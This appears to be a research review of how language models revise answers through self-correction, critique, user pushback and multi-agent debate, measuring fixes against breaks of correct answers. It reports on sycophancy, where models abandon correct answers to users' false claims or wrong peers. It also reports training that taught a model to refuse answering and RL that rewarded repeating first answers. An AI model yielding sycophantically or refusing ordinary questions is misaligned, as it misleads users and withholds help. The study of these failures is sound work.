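Seven of the sixteen studies give numbers for both fixes and breaks in their main results. They are six of the eleven studies from 2026 and one of the five older ones. The selection of studies favours this difference, so it may not reflect progress in reporting. Miscorrections are the most neglected count, and only Tanveer and Hao et al. report them in full.

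No study fills every column. Hao and colleagues come closest, with all the counts and a control that starts from the same first answers. Basta and colleagues also use a control, a neutral request to double-check. After that request, models changed 0% to 21% of their correct answers and 3% to 40% of their wrong ones. But the study kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times, and capped the correct and wrong sets at 150 each, so these rates have no natural initial accuracy to go with them.

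### How the four setups differ

Studies of self-correction nearly always report accuracy before and after revision, because they set out to measure whether it changes. They report changes to individual answers less often. Zhang tabulates all four outcomes for eight of 82 combinations of model and task, and gives only accuracies for the other 74. These studies rarely include re-ask controls, perhaps because a neutral second request looks like a form of self-correction itself.

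Critique studies often measure only the critic's verdicts. These are still useful if they cover correct work as well as faulty work, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri show. With one wording, putting a completed check and repair earlier in the conversation lowered three models' false-alarm rates by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points, and their detection rates by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. These rates don't measure whether a reviser would have acted on the flags. Tanveer did follow the flags through to the revised answers, but compared each reviewer with no revision, not with a second attempt made without the critique.

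Pushback studies are the most likely to try several settings, since rewording a challenge takes little work. Huang and Zhang compare SycoLens with 14 earlier methods, which gives a wider view than four rows can. By their coding, ten of the 15 methods score changed answers against a known truth, and seven of the 14 earlier methods have a partial matched control. Not all of the ten report both sides, since one of them, the study by Sharma and colleagues, counted only the correct answers that models abandoned.

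Debate studies tend to report the group's accuracy more prominently than changes in individual answers. Wynn and colleagues tabulate the majority vote before and after discussion for ten groups, but show individual changes in both directions only in bar charts. Studies are starting to add controls. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) compared debate among copies of Qwen3-8B with private self-revision, using the same number of calls. Each method ended with the correct answer on three questions where the other did not, and six questions are far too few to show that the methods are equivalent. The two runs also sampled their first answers separately, so the starting votes matched on only 162 of the 200 questions. Using the same first answers in both runs would have made them match on all 200.

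Hussain and Nielbo did not ask models a second time without peers, but they offer indirect evidence that the peers influenced the changes. In 84% to 89% of the cases where models abandoned a correct answer, depending on the question set, they switched to exactly the answer the peers had named. Random instability would have spread the new answers more widely.

### Recovering missing counts

Published totals often narrow down counts that a paper leaves out. Suppose a procedure starts with a correct answers and w wrong ones, and ends with a′ correct. If it fixes f and breaks b, then

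b − f = a − a′

where f can't exceed w and b can't exceed a. Reitich applied this to the GPT-4 results of Huang and colleagues on 200 grade-school maths problems. One round of self-correction lowered the number of correct answers from 191 to 183, so breaks outnumbered fixes by eight. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with. GPT-4 therefore fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17.

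Knowing the rules of a procedure can settle how many answers were fixed and how many were broken. In another run, Huang and colleagues used the answer key to leave correct answers unchanged, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. Since no correct answer could be broken, exactly four errors were fixed.

The same arithmetic gives much looser limits elsewhere:

| Published result | Correct before → after | Fixed | Broken | Break rate |
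|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K, one round | 191 → 183 of 200 | 0–9 | 8–17 | 4.2%–8.9% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K, with answer key | 191 → 195 of 200 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA, one round | 164 → 159 of 200 | 0–36 | 5–41 | 3.0%–25.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K, one round | 124 → 87 of 200 | 0–76 | 37–113 | 29.8%–91.1% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini in debate, CommonSenseQA | 378 → 374 of 500 | 0–122 | 4–126 | 1.1%–33.3% |

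Except in the run with the answer key, the fix rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The totals establish a minimum break rate, but the upper limit on that rate is tight only when the model makes few errors.

When a study reports accuracy before and after revision, also knowing the share of answers left unchanged can greatly narrow the possible numbers of fixes and breaks. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 had kept 74.7% of its first answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems, so it had changed about 334. Its correct answers fell from 1,001 to 985, so there were 16 more breaks than fixes. Since fixes, breaks and miscorrections together make up the 334 changes, there were at most 159 fixes and 175 breaks. Without the number of changes, those limits would have been about twice as high.

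If a paper gives the break rate but not the fix rate, the accuracy identity can be solved for F:

F = (change in accuracy + pB) / (1 − p)

In the FlipFlop experiment, GPT-4 started at 88.4% accuracy, changed 10.4% of its correct answers and lost 6.4 points. That implies it fixed about 24% of its wrong answers, which is consistent with the 30.3% of wrong answers it changed. The estimate is rough because it multiplies averages taken over seven tasks, which doesn't generally give the average of the products. An error of one percentage point in the share of all answers that went from correct to wrong would move the estimated fix rate by almost nine points.

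The numbers of fixes and breaks can also be recovered from a McNemar statistic and the difference between them, d. Their total is (|d| − 1)² divided by the statistic. Smoothed rates can be converted back to counts in a similar way. When Qwen 2.5 chose between two Llama 3.2 answers to each GSM8K problem, Reitich reported smoothed rates of 11.93% for fixes and 1.64% for breaks. With 372 wrong and 947 correct first answers, only 44 fixes and 15 breaks produce those rates.

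Studies also use different denominators for their percentages. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o copies that reconsidered alone changed 1,923 of 5,200 answers to disputed questions, with 727 fixes, 452 breaks and 744 miscorrections. Fixes made up 37.8% of the changes, but the fix rate F was 22.2%, because it is calculated over the 3,282 answers that were wrong to start with. The break rate B, calculated over the 1,918 answers that were initially correct, was 23.6%.

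When the copies saw one another's answers, the published counts give only a range for the number of breaks and fixes. At least 501 correct answers broke, because that many changed to a peer's wrong answer, and at most 295 others could have broken. The number of correct answers rose by 395, so there were between 896 and 1,191 fixes. B was therefore between 26% and 42% and F between 27% and 36%, both higher than when the copies reconsidered alone. d′ could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, compared with 0.6 without peers, so it is unclear whether seeing peers' answers improved discrimination.

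Even a published limit on a rate can show whether pushback would lower a model's accuracy. Five of the seven models tested by Basta and colleagues gave up at least 53% of their correct answers under every type of pressure. If such a model accepted every valid correction, its break-even accuracy would still be at most 65%. A more accurate model with those rates would become less accurate if users always disagreed with it, even if they supplied the right answer every time it was wrong. The two GPT-6 models in the study gave up at most 25% of their correct answers, and their d′ of 1.5 to 1.8 was well above that of the other five.

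### The procedures on one plane

When both rates are known, each procedure can be plotted as a point, with the break rate on the horizontal axis and the fix rate on the vertical axis. Two lines through the origin make the plot easier to read.

The diagonal is where F equals B. Random revision can't lie above it, because the repair rate can't exceed 100%. So a point above the diagonal beats random revision, and its break-even accuracy is above 50%.

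The break-even line has a slope of p/(1 − p), and a procedure above it raises accuracy. Answering afresh also falls on this line on average, so comparing the initial and break-even accuracies tests whether a procedure improves on both the first answers and fresh ones.

| Task | Procedure and source | Initial accuracy | Break rate | Fix rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | OLMo-3.1-32B checks itself (Zhang) | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% |
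| BoolQ | Llama-3.1-70B checks itself (Zhang) | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| BoolQ | Llama 3 8B, confidence prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 69.5% |
| BoolQ | Llama 3 8B, asked again (Yang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 14.0% | 29.8% | 68.0% |
| BoolQ | Llama 3 8B, critique prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 62.3% | 45.4% | 62.3% | 57.8% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B checks itself (Zhang) | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% |
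| GSM8K | Phi-4-reasoning-plus checks itself (Zhang) | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 91.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B checks itself (Zhang) | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 chooses between two Llama 3.2 answers (Reitich) | 71.8% | 1.6% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| Generated arithmetic | Llama 3.2 sees Mistral's solution (Reitich) | 83.8% | 27.2% | 39.5% | 59.2% |
| Generated arithmetic | Mistral sees Llama 3.2's solution (Reitich) | 34.6% | 5.8% | 80.4% | 93.3% |
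| Olympiad maths | Flash-Lite reviews itself (Tanveer) | 52.0% | 5.8% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Olympiad maths | gpt-oss-20b reviews Flash-Lite (Tanveer) | 52.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Boolean satisfiability | DeepSeek V3.1 checks itself (Stav and colleagues) | 79% | 0.5% | 68% | 99.3% |
| MMLU | GPT-4 Turbo, asked again (Yang and colleagues) | 84.3% | 11.6% | 49.6% | 81.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-4B challenged, short replies (Lee) | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% |
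| MMLU | Qwen3-4B challenged, long replies (Lee) | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, disputed questions | GPT-4o copies reconsider alone (Hao and colleagues) | 36.9% | 23.6% | 22.2% | 48.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, all questions | Majority vote of the same copies (Hao and colleagues) | 76.2% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 84.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 checks itself (Stav and colleagues) | 11% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |
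| Trivia | Gemma 3 27B checks itself (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*) | 75.5% | about 0.8% | about 17% | about 96% |
| Trivia | Qwen2.5-7B, bare challenge (Tran) | 59.5% | 59.7% | 14.8% | 19.9% |
| COVID-19 claims | People hear two debaters (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 15.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% |
| COVID-19 claims | People hear one adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% | 30.9% | 45.7% | 59.6% |

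Of the 24 points, 21 lie above the diagonal. This is easy to achieve, since a model that is right more than half the time would also land there by answering again from scratch.

Miscorrection counts are needed to tell whether the three exceptions did better than random revision. The GPT-4o copies did better, changing 44.8% of their wrong answers and only 23.6% of their correct ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct, so random revision with the same break rate would have fixed only about 12% of the wrong answers, while the copies fixed a share slightly below their 23.6% break rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, the published counts don't separate miscorrections from unchanged errors, so this comparison isn't possible.

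Sixteen points lie above their break-even lines and eight lie below. Three of the losses (Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Qwen3-4B with short replies, and the people who heard one adviser) and one of the gains (Flash-Lite's self-review) are small enough to be due to chance. These counts don't give a success rate for revision in general, because the table includes only procedures whose researchers published enough data to place them. A point above the line also doesn't prove that the model checked anything, since a second pass may only finish a solution that the first cut short.

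Break-even accuracy, in the last column, is a poor basis for ranking the procedures because, like F/B, it doesn't show how large the two rates are. OLMo on BoolQ and Mistral on arithmetic have almost the same value, 93.6% and 93.3%, although Mistral fixed nearly four times as large a share of its errors. If these rates held for a model with a starting accuracy of 60%, OLMo's would add 7 points and Mistral's would add 29. Mistral was also given a stronger model's worked solution, while OLMo had only its own answer.

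Ranking by distance from the diagonal is no fairer, because the task affects both rates. Hussain and Nielbo used the same 23 models on every task, always with peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. The models replaced a correct answer with the peers' answer 22.8% of the time on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The repair rate also differs between tasks, so two equally good detectors of error would be at different distances from the diagonal if they were tested on different tasks.

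Models also differ in their first answers to the same task. Hussain and Nielbo split correct MMLU answers by whether models kept them when a single peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers then overturned 14.7% of the answers that had been kept and 73.4% of those that had not. A model with more lucky guesses among its correct answers will therefore have a higher break rate than another model that evaluates its peers' answers equally well.

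The fairest comparisons in the table are between procedures that revised the same first answers. These include the three prompts for Llama 3 8B on BoolQ, whose results lie close to a single trade-off curve, and the two reviewers of Flash-Lite's answers. Of the two reviewers, gpt-oss-20b had the higher fix rate and the lower break rate, so it would do better at any initial accuracy for which those rates hold, but the sample is too small to establish which reviewer is better.

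## Improving the trade-off and deciding when to revise

A new prompt or training method improves revision if it breaks fewer correct answers at the same fix rate, or fixes more errors at the same break rate. Either result puts the procedure above its old trade-off curve. If both rates rise or both fall, the change may have moved only the criterion. An evaluator can then compare d′, or check whether the new method does better than applying the old one to a random share of the questions. A higher F/B ratio, like the one TrueMAD achieved, does not by itself show better discrimination.

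Moving the criterion can still be useful, but developers often present the shift as a cure for sycophancy or conformity and measure only the outcome that improved.

### Six ways to resist wrong peers

Hussain and Nielbo measured how readily 23 open models follow invented peers, then tested six methods for making the models more independent. They scored each method on resistance (1 − B), the share of correct answers a model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer, and receptivity (F), the share of wrong answers it replaces when all its peers give the correct one.

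Five of the methods require an immediate answer. Devil's Advocate, for example, adds a peer who disagrees with the others but is also wrong. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote themselves, asks the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name. The sixth method, reasoning-first, has the model work through the question in up to 2,048 tokens before it commits to an answer. The table gives the average changes in percentage points:

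| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
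| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

On each set of questions, the five immediate-answer methods and the untreated models lie close to one downward-sloping line, with an R² between 0.80 and 0.90. The slope is also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets, so averaging over different models doesn't explain the pattern. Reflection raised average resistance on MMLU from 74.9% to about 83% and lowered receptivity from 59.6% to about 44%. These averages give a d′ of 0.9 before reflection and 0.8 after, so the models changed their answers less often but got no better at telling when they should.

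Reflection could still raise overall accuracy. If a model's peers always disagreed with it and were right whenever it was wrong, the gain of 7.9 points on correct answers would outweigh the loss of 15.3 points on wrong ones as long as the model's initial accuracy was above about 66%. Below that, the same prompt would lower overall accuracy.

Hussain and Nielbo explain the line by arguing that a confident wrong group and a confident right group look the same in the conversation. A prompt can therefore shift the model towards its own answer or its peers' answer, but can't help it identify which is correct. The results for dissenting peers fit this explanation. Adding one correct peer to a wrong majority lowered conformity on MMLU by 7.5 points, whereas the wrong dissenter in Devil's Advocate made little difference.

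Reasoning can add information about the question. On the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning-first raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. This raised d′ from about 0.9 to 1.4, a change that a shift in criterion alone could not produce. On the 37 subjects that depend on recall, neither rate clearly changed. GPQA questions also allow derivations, but these models answered only 36.9% of those questions correctly, so their derivations were seldom a reliable check.

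The improvement is less certain than the line. The 95% interval for receptivity runs from +0.4 to +19.2 points, and the researchers divided the subjects after seeing the difference between datasets, although a rater who knew only the written rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The models also gave their first answers without reasoning, so reasoning alone might have fixed some errors. A condition with reasoning but no peers would measure that.

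### Deference to users and to better sources

The same trade-off appears when the pressure comes from a user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model gives in to a user's false claim through the same process it uses to learn from a document or a tool. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own, and varied who suggested it. For half the questions, the model was initially wrong and the suggestion was correct.

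Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so by that measure it is far less sycophantic. But when the prompt attributed the suggestion to a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. So low deference to users can come with low deference to sources presented as reliable. These percentages pool good and bad suggestions, so they don't measure which model was better at telling them apart.

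Some of this difference between models may reflect how sure each was of its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also looked at changes within each model. They added system prompts that discouraged deference to the user, and for two open models they tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations. The models then adopted the user's answers less often, but they also adopted the reliable source's answers less often, although the prompts mentioned only the user. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

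The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in the open models. They set 1,000 of each model's billions of weights to zero, choosing those that seemed to support giving way to users. The models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and wordings, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources when their first answers were wrong. When the researchers repeated the search with examples that involved only reliable sources, it selected about a third of the same weights, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share part of their mechanism, though perhaps not all of it, so it may be possible to change one somewhat without changing the other.

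A desire to please the user seems to explain little of this. The models followed the user's false claims about equally often whether or not they were told that only an independent grader would see the answer.

### Training and steering against pressure

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training can separate the two behaviours. After a correct answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the model received a note with evidence for the correct one. The researchers trained four open models to keep correct answers under pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, show how much the outcome depends on the task:

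| Questions | Resist only: breaks under pressure | Resist only: fixes with evidence | Both: breaks under pressure | Both: fixes with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

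Training only to resist lowered the break rate in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those it also made the model worse at using evidence. Training both to resist and to use evidence improved both behaviours in nine of the 16. These nine successes matter as much as the seven failures that Ma and colleagues emphasize, because a shift in criterion can't improve both behaviours. However, the reference notes always supported the correct answer, so a model could do well by trusting anything that looks like a reference note and ignoring anything a user merely asserts. Such a model would be easy to mislead with a false note.

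Steering produced smaller gains. The activation changes that accompanied yielding and updating pointed in similar directions, so the researchers removed the shared part from each before steering. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 settings then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

Lee's steering experiment is a clearer case of a shift in criterion. When Qwen3-4B had to answer the challenge without reasoning, steering cut its break rate from 6.1% to zero and its fix rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, while accuracy stayed the same. Two steering directions designed to be more selective moved the model along the same trade-off between the two rates. A simple instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

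This may partly reflect the lack of room to reason. Lee trained a classifier on the model's activations to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then tested whether it also predicted which correct answers the model would abandon. It did when short length limits cut the replies off, as would be expected if one general tendency to change drove both outcomes. When replies could run to 1,024 tokens, the classifier added nothing to what the model's confidence already predicted. Steering might therefore be more selective when a model can finish its reasoning, but in Lee's one steering test with longer replies, on OLMo-2 7B, steering had no effect beyond that of a random direction.

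### Training on good and bad persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models argue about trivia questions and explored several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it contained or later led to, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version of the training data contained only cases where the model should resist persuasion, one only cases where it should accept it, and one an equal mix.

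The test dialogues were also split evenly between ones where the model had a correct answer and another speaker argued for a wrong one, and ones where the roles were reversed.

| Model | Training | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B | resist only | 22.4% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | balanced | 59.2% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 59.2% | 72.9% |
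| Llama-3.1-8B | resist only | 19.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | balanced | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | none | 61.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | resist only | 13.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | balanced | 68.7% | 19.6% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, balanced training nearly halved the break rate and left the fix rate unchanged. For Llama-3.1-70B, it lowered the break rate and raised the fix rate. Mistral fixed fewer errors after training, but its trade-off was still much better. Applying the untrained Mistral's revisions to a random 63% of questions would have given the same break rate of 47%, with a fix rate of only 41%.

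A one-sided test can miss a loss of accuracy, as the 70B model also shows. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues challenged it with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell by 33 points before training and by only 0.4 points after resist-only training. But resist-only training had already lowered its accuracy before the challenge from 73.1% to 43.9%, because some training runs had taught it to refuse to answer. With balanced training, its accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after.

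To find out how a trained 8B model chose between its own answer and the alternative, the researchers predicted its decisions from several features of the dialogue. The probabilities the model assigned to the two answers were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers, as better discrimination requires. But it never had to find a correct answer by itself, because the other speaker supplied one whenever the model's own answer was wrong.

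### Reinforcement learning for self-correction

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains a model to correct its answers without being given the right ones. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs that it produces itself. When the team simply rewarded correct second answers, the model soon learned to repeat its first answer. On the training problems, giving the best possible answer first and keeping it earns as much reward as correcting a mistake, so the training did not favor learning to correct.

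*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports another obstacle. Under standard reinforcement learning, at most 0.3% of samples went from wrong to correct, so the model had very few successful corrections to learn from.

SCoRe trains in two stages. In the first, it improves the second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, which breaks the habit of repeating them. In the second stage, it trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

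bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Compared with leaving the answer unchanged, a fix gains 1 + α and a break loses 1 + α. The bonus therefore adds α to both the gain and the loss, so fixes and breaks still have equal weight.

Kumar and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, and the counts and rates below are calculated from those shares. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash for the 500 maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Pair-SFT, an alternative, trains a model to imitate examples of a wrong solution followed by a correct one.

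| Task and training | Initial accuracy | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, none | 52.6% | 23 of 237 | 79 of 263 | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Maths, Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 27 of 238 | 18 of 262 | 11.3% | 6.9% | 54.2% |
| Maths, SCoRe | 60.0% | 29 of 200 | 7 of 300 | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 13 of 76 | 8 of 88 | 17.1% | 9.1% | 56.7% |
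| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 7 of 72 | 10 of 92 | 9.7% | 10.9% | 54.3% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 25 of 78 | 5 of 86 | 32.1% | 5.8% | 64.6% |

SCoRe had the highest fix rate and the lowest break rate on both tasks. Compared with the untrained model, it clearly broke fewer correct answers in maths, but the rise in fixes could be chance. On HumanEval, the rise in fixes is clear and the drop in breaks could be chance. The trained and untrained models also gave different first answers, so their errors may not be equally hard to fix. But in maths, SCoRe's fix rate was 6.2 times its break rate, while answering afresh at the same accuracy would give a ratio of about 1.5.

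The rise in final maths accuracy, from 41.4% to 64.4%, overstates what revision contributed. A model that the SCoRe team trained to answer only once scored 61.8%, just 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy after two attempts. Revision compares better when the number of solutions is held equal. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using revisions for half of the solutions raised it by 10.5 points.

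Pair-SFT shows that training can easily push the criterion to an extreme. When the training data also included examples in which a correct answer stays the same, the maths model stopped correcting altogether, so it fixed no errors and broke no correct answers.

Later methods try to make correction easier to learn. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models struggle with SCoRe's approach, and it rewards improvement between turns differently. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to check its first answer and revise only if the check finds an error. On 500 maths problems, revision raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 62.2% to 65.2% with PAG and from 61.9% to 63.9% with the team's own version of SCoRe. Ordinary two-turn training, without SCoRe's extra stage, did about as well as SCoRe, with a rise from 62.1% to 64.0%. For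 Llama 3 8B, revision added 1.6 points with PAG and 3.2 with SCoRe, though PAG's final accuracy was higher because its first answers were better. These comparisons give only accuracies, so they don't show whether checking first reduced the number of correct answers broken.

Training a model only to correct mistakes doesn't seem to help it when another model argues against its answers. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) retrained two open models with SCoRe, and the models still abandoned correct answers about as often as before. Abbasloo and Cheng then had each model answer, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and answer again. The reward penalized abandoning a correct answer as much as rejecting a valid correction.

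Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave up 46.7% of its correct answers when the challenger was wrong, and reached the correct answer 84.1% of the time when the challenger was right. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 74.9% and 93.2%. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.1 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma, so both models discriminated to some extent, although Abbasloo and Cheng call their behavior close to unconditional surrender. After training, with eleven leading models as challengers, the share of correct answers given up was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen and 36 points lower for Gemma than for the same models with ordinary accuracy training, but this drop alone doesn't prove better discrimination.

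### Deciding question by question

A gate is a rule for deciding, for each question, whether to run the revision. It uses only what is available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence, so skipping a revision also saves the compute needed to run it. A rule for choosing between the first answer and a second one may be more accurate, but it doesn't save that compute because the second answer must always be generated.

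Zhang trained classifiers to act as gates and compared them with keeping every first answer and with always revising. The features included the model's confidence and whether a program could read the answer. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model and task | Keep | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
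| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

A gate has to beat both keeping the first answers and always revising. Its accuracy gain over keeping the first answers is the fixes it lets through minus the breaks it lets through, divided by the number of questions. Its gain over always revising is the breaks it blocks minus the fixes it blocks, divided by the same number. If all three accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ were measured on the same 3,270 questions, the gate let through at least 170 fixes and blocked at least 448 breaks.

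The gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revision. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate added just 0.6 points to the gain from revision itself. Comparing the gated answers only with the first answers would have attributed the full 26-point improvement to the gate.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions kept separate from its training, so the gains may be overstated. Even with gains that may be too high, choosing one of the three policies for each model and task gave lower accuracy than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

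A gate can fail because it has too little information about the model's errors. Lee used gates to steer a model towards keeping its answer when the answer seemed right and, in some versions, towards changing it when it seemed wrong. The gates predicted whether a first answer was correct with an area under the curve of 0.81, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. They raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for an oracle gate, which was given the correctness of each answer. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points, so even perfect error detection helps little if the intervention is weak.

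### Weighing breaks and computation

Accuracy treats a fix and a break as equally important and a second pass as free. Zhang gives a more general formula for the value of a gate compared with keeping every answer:

ΔU = P(revise and fix) − λ · P(revise and break) − η · E(cost of revision)

The probabilities are shares of all questions. As in the rule for the best threshold, λ is the harm of breaking a correct answer relative to the benefit of fixing a wrong one. η is the weight on added computation, which counts only for questions that the gate sends for revision. Zhang's comparisons use λ = 1 and η = 0.

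The formula also shows that a gate needs to predict whether the chance of a fix, minus λ times the chance of a break, is greater than η times the cost. If it is, the answer is worth revising. An answer can be almost certainly wrong and still not be worth revising if the model has little chance of fixing it.

In the constructed case of 100 questions, always revising fixes 8 answers and breaks 8. Suppose a gate lets through 6 of the fixes and 2 of the breaks, and each break counts as much as λ fixes. With λ = 1, always revising has a net gain of zero and the gate has a net gain of 4 answers. With λ = 2, always revising has a net loss equivalent to 8 answers, while the gate still gains 2. With λ = 4, the gate has a net loss equivalent to 2 answers, so keeping every first answer is better.

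The computation that revision takes can matter as much as the correct answers it breaks. OLMo-3.1-32B gained 56 correct answers by revising all 3,270 of its BoolQ answers, or about one for every 58 revisions. That much extra computation is worthwhile for a medical question but not for a quiz.

### Why outside checks can help

An instruction such as "be careful" gives the model no evidence about whether its answer is right, because the instruction is the same either way. It can help only by getting the model to make better use of what it already knows, as a prompt to reason or a list of error types sometimes does. A test, a tool or a reference can add evidence that the model doesn't have.

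Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this can be worth. If two sources of evidence make independent errors and both follow the standard bell curves, the best combination of them has

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Suppose a model checks its own yes-or-no answers with a d′ of 1.22, like Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, and an outside check has a d′ of 2. The two checks combined have a d′ of 2.34. For a model that starts at 90% accuracy, adding the outside check raises the largest possible gain from revision from 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points. The gain will be smaller if the outside check tends to miss the same errors as the model, which is one reason to prefer a reviewer from another model family, such as gpt-oss-20b for Gemini's answers.

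Some checks give stronger evidence than a bell curve allows. A program that fails a valid unit test is certainly wrong, although passing the test doesn't prove it correct. A reference can also improve the repair rate by supplying the right answer, as the database values did in the chemistry study. *MemMend* (2026), a system for questions about stored conversations and records, combines a reference with a simple gate. The gate selects a response if it is longer than 20 words, if it declines to answer, or if the question is about a list or quantity. An editor then keeps each selected response or makes a small correction, and must link every correction to a passage in the source.

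Hussain and Nielbo predict that a search or a tool would lift models above their line even where reasoning fails, but they did not test this. Models also tend to trust outside checks even when the checks are wrong. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a false answer from a lookup tool was among the most persuasive suggestions. Evaluators should therefore measure how often a check contradicts correct answers before letting a model act on its results.

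### A decision procedure

These steps apply to one revision procedure on one kind of question:

1. **Measure both rates.** Collect first answers to a sample of questions like those the system will face, run the revision on all of them, and calculate p, F and B with intervals. Run a re-ask control from the same first answers. If it does equally well, use the simpler request.
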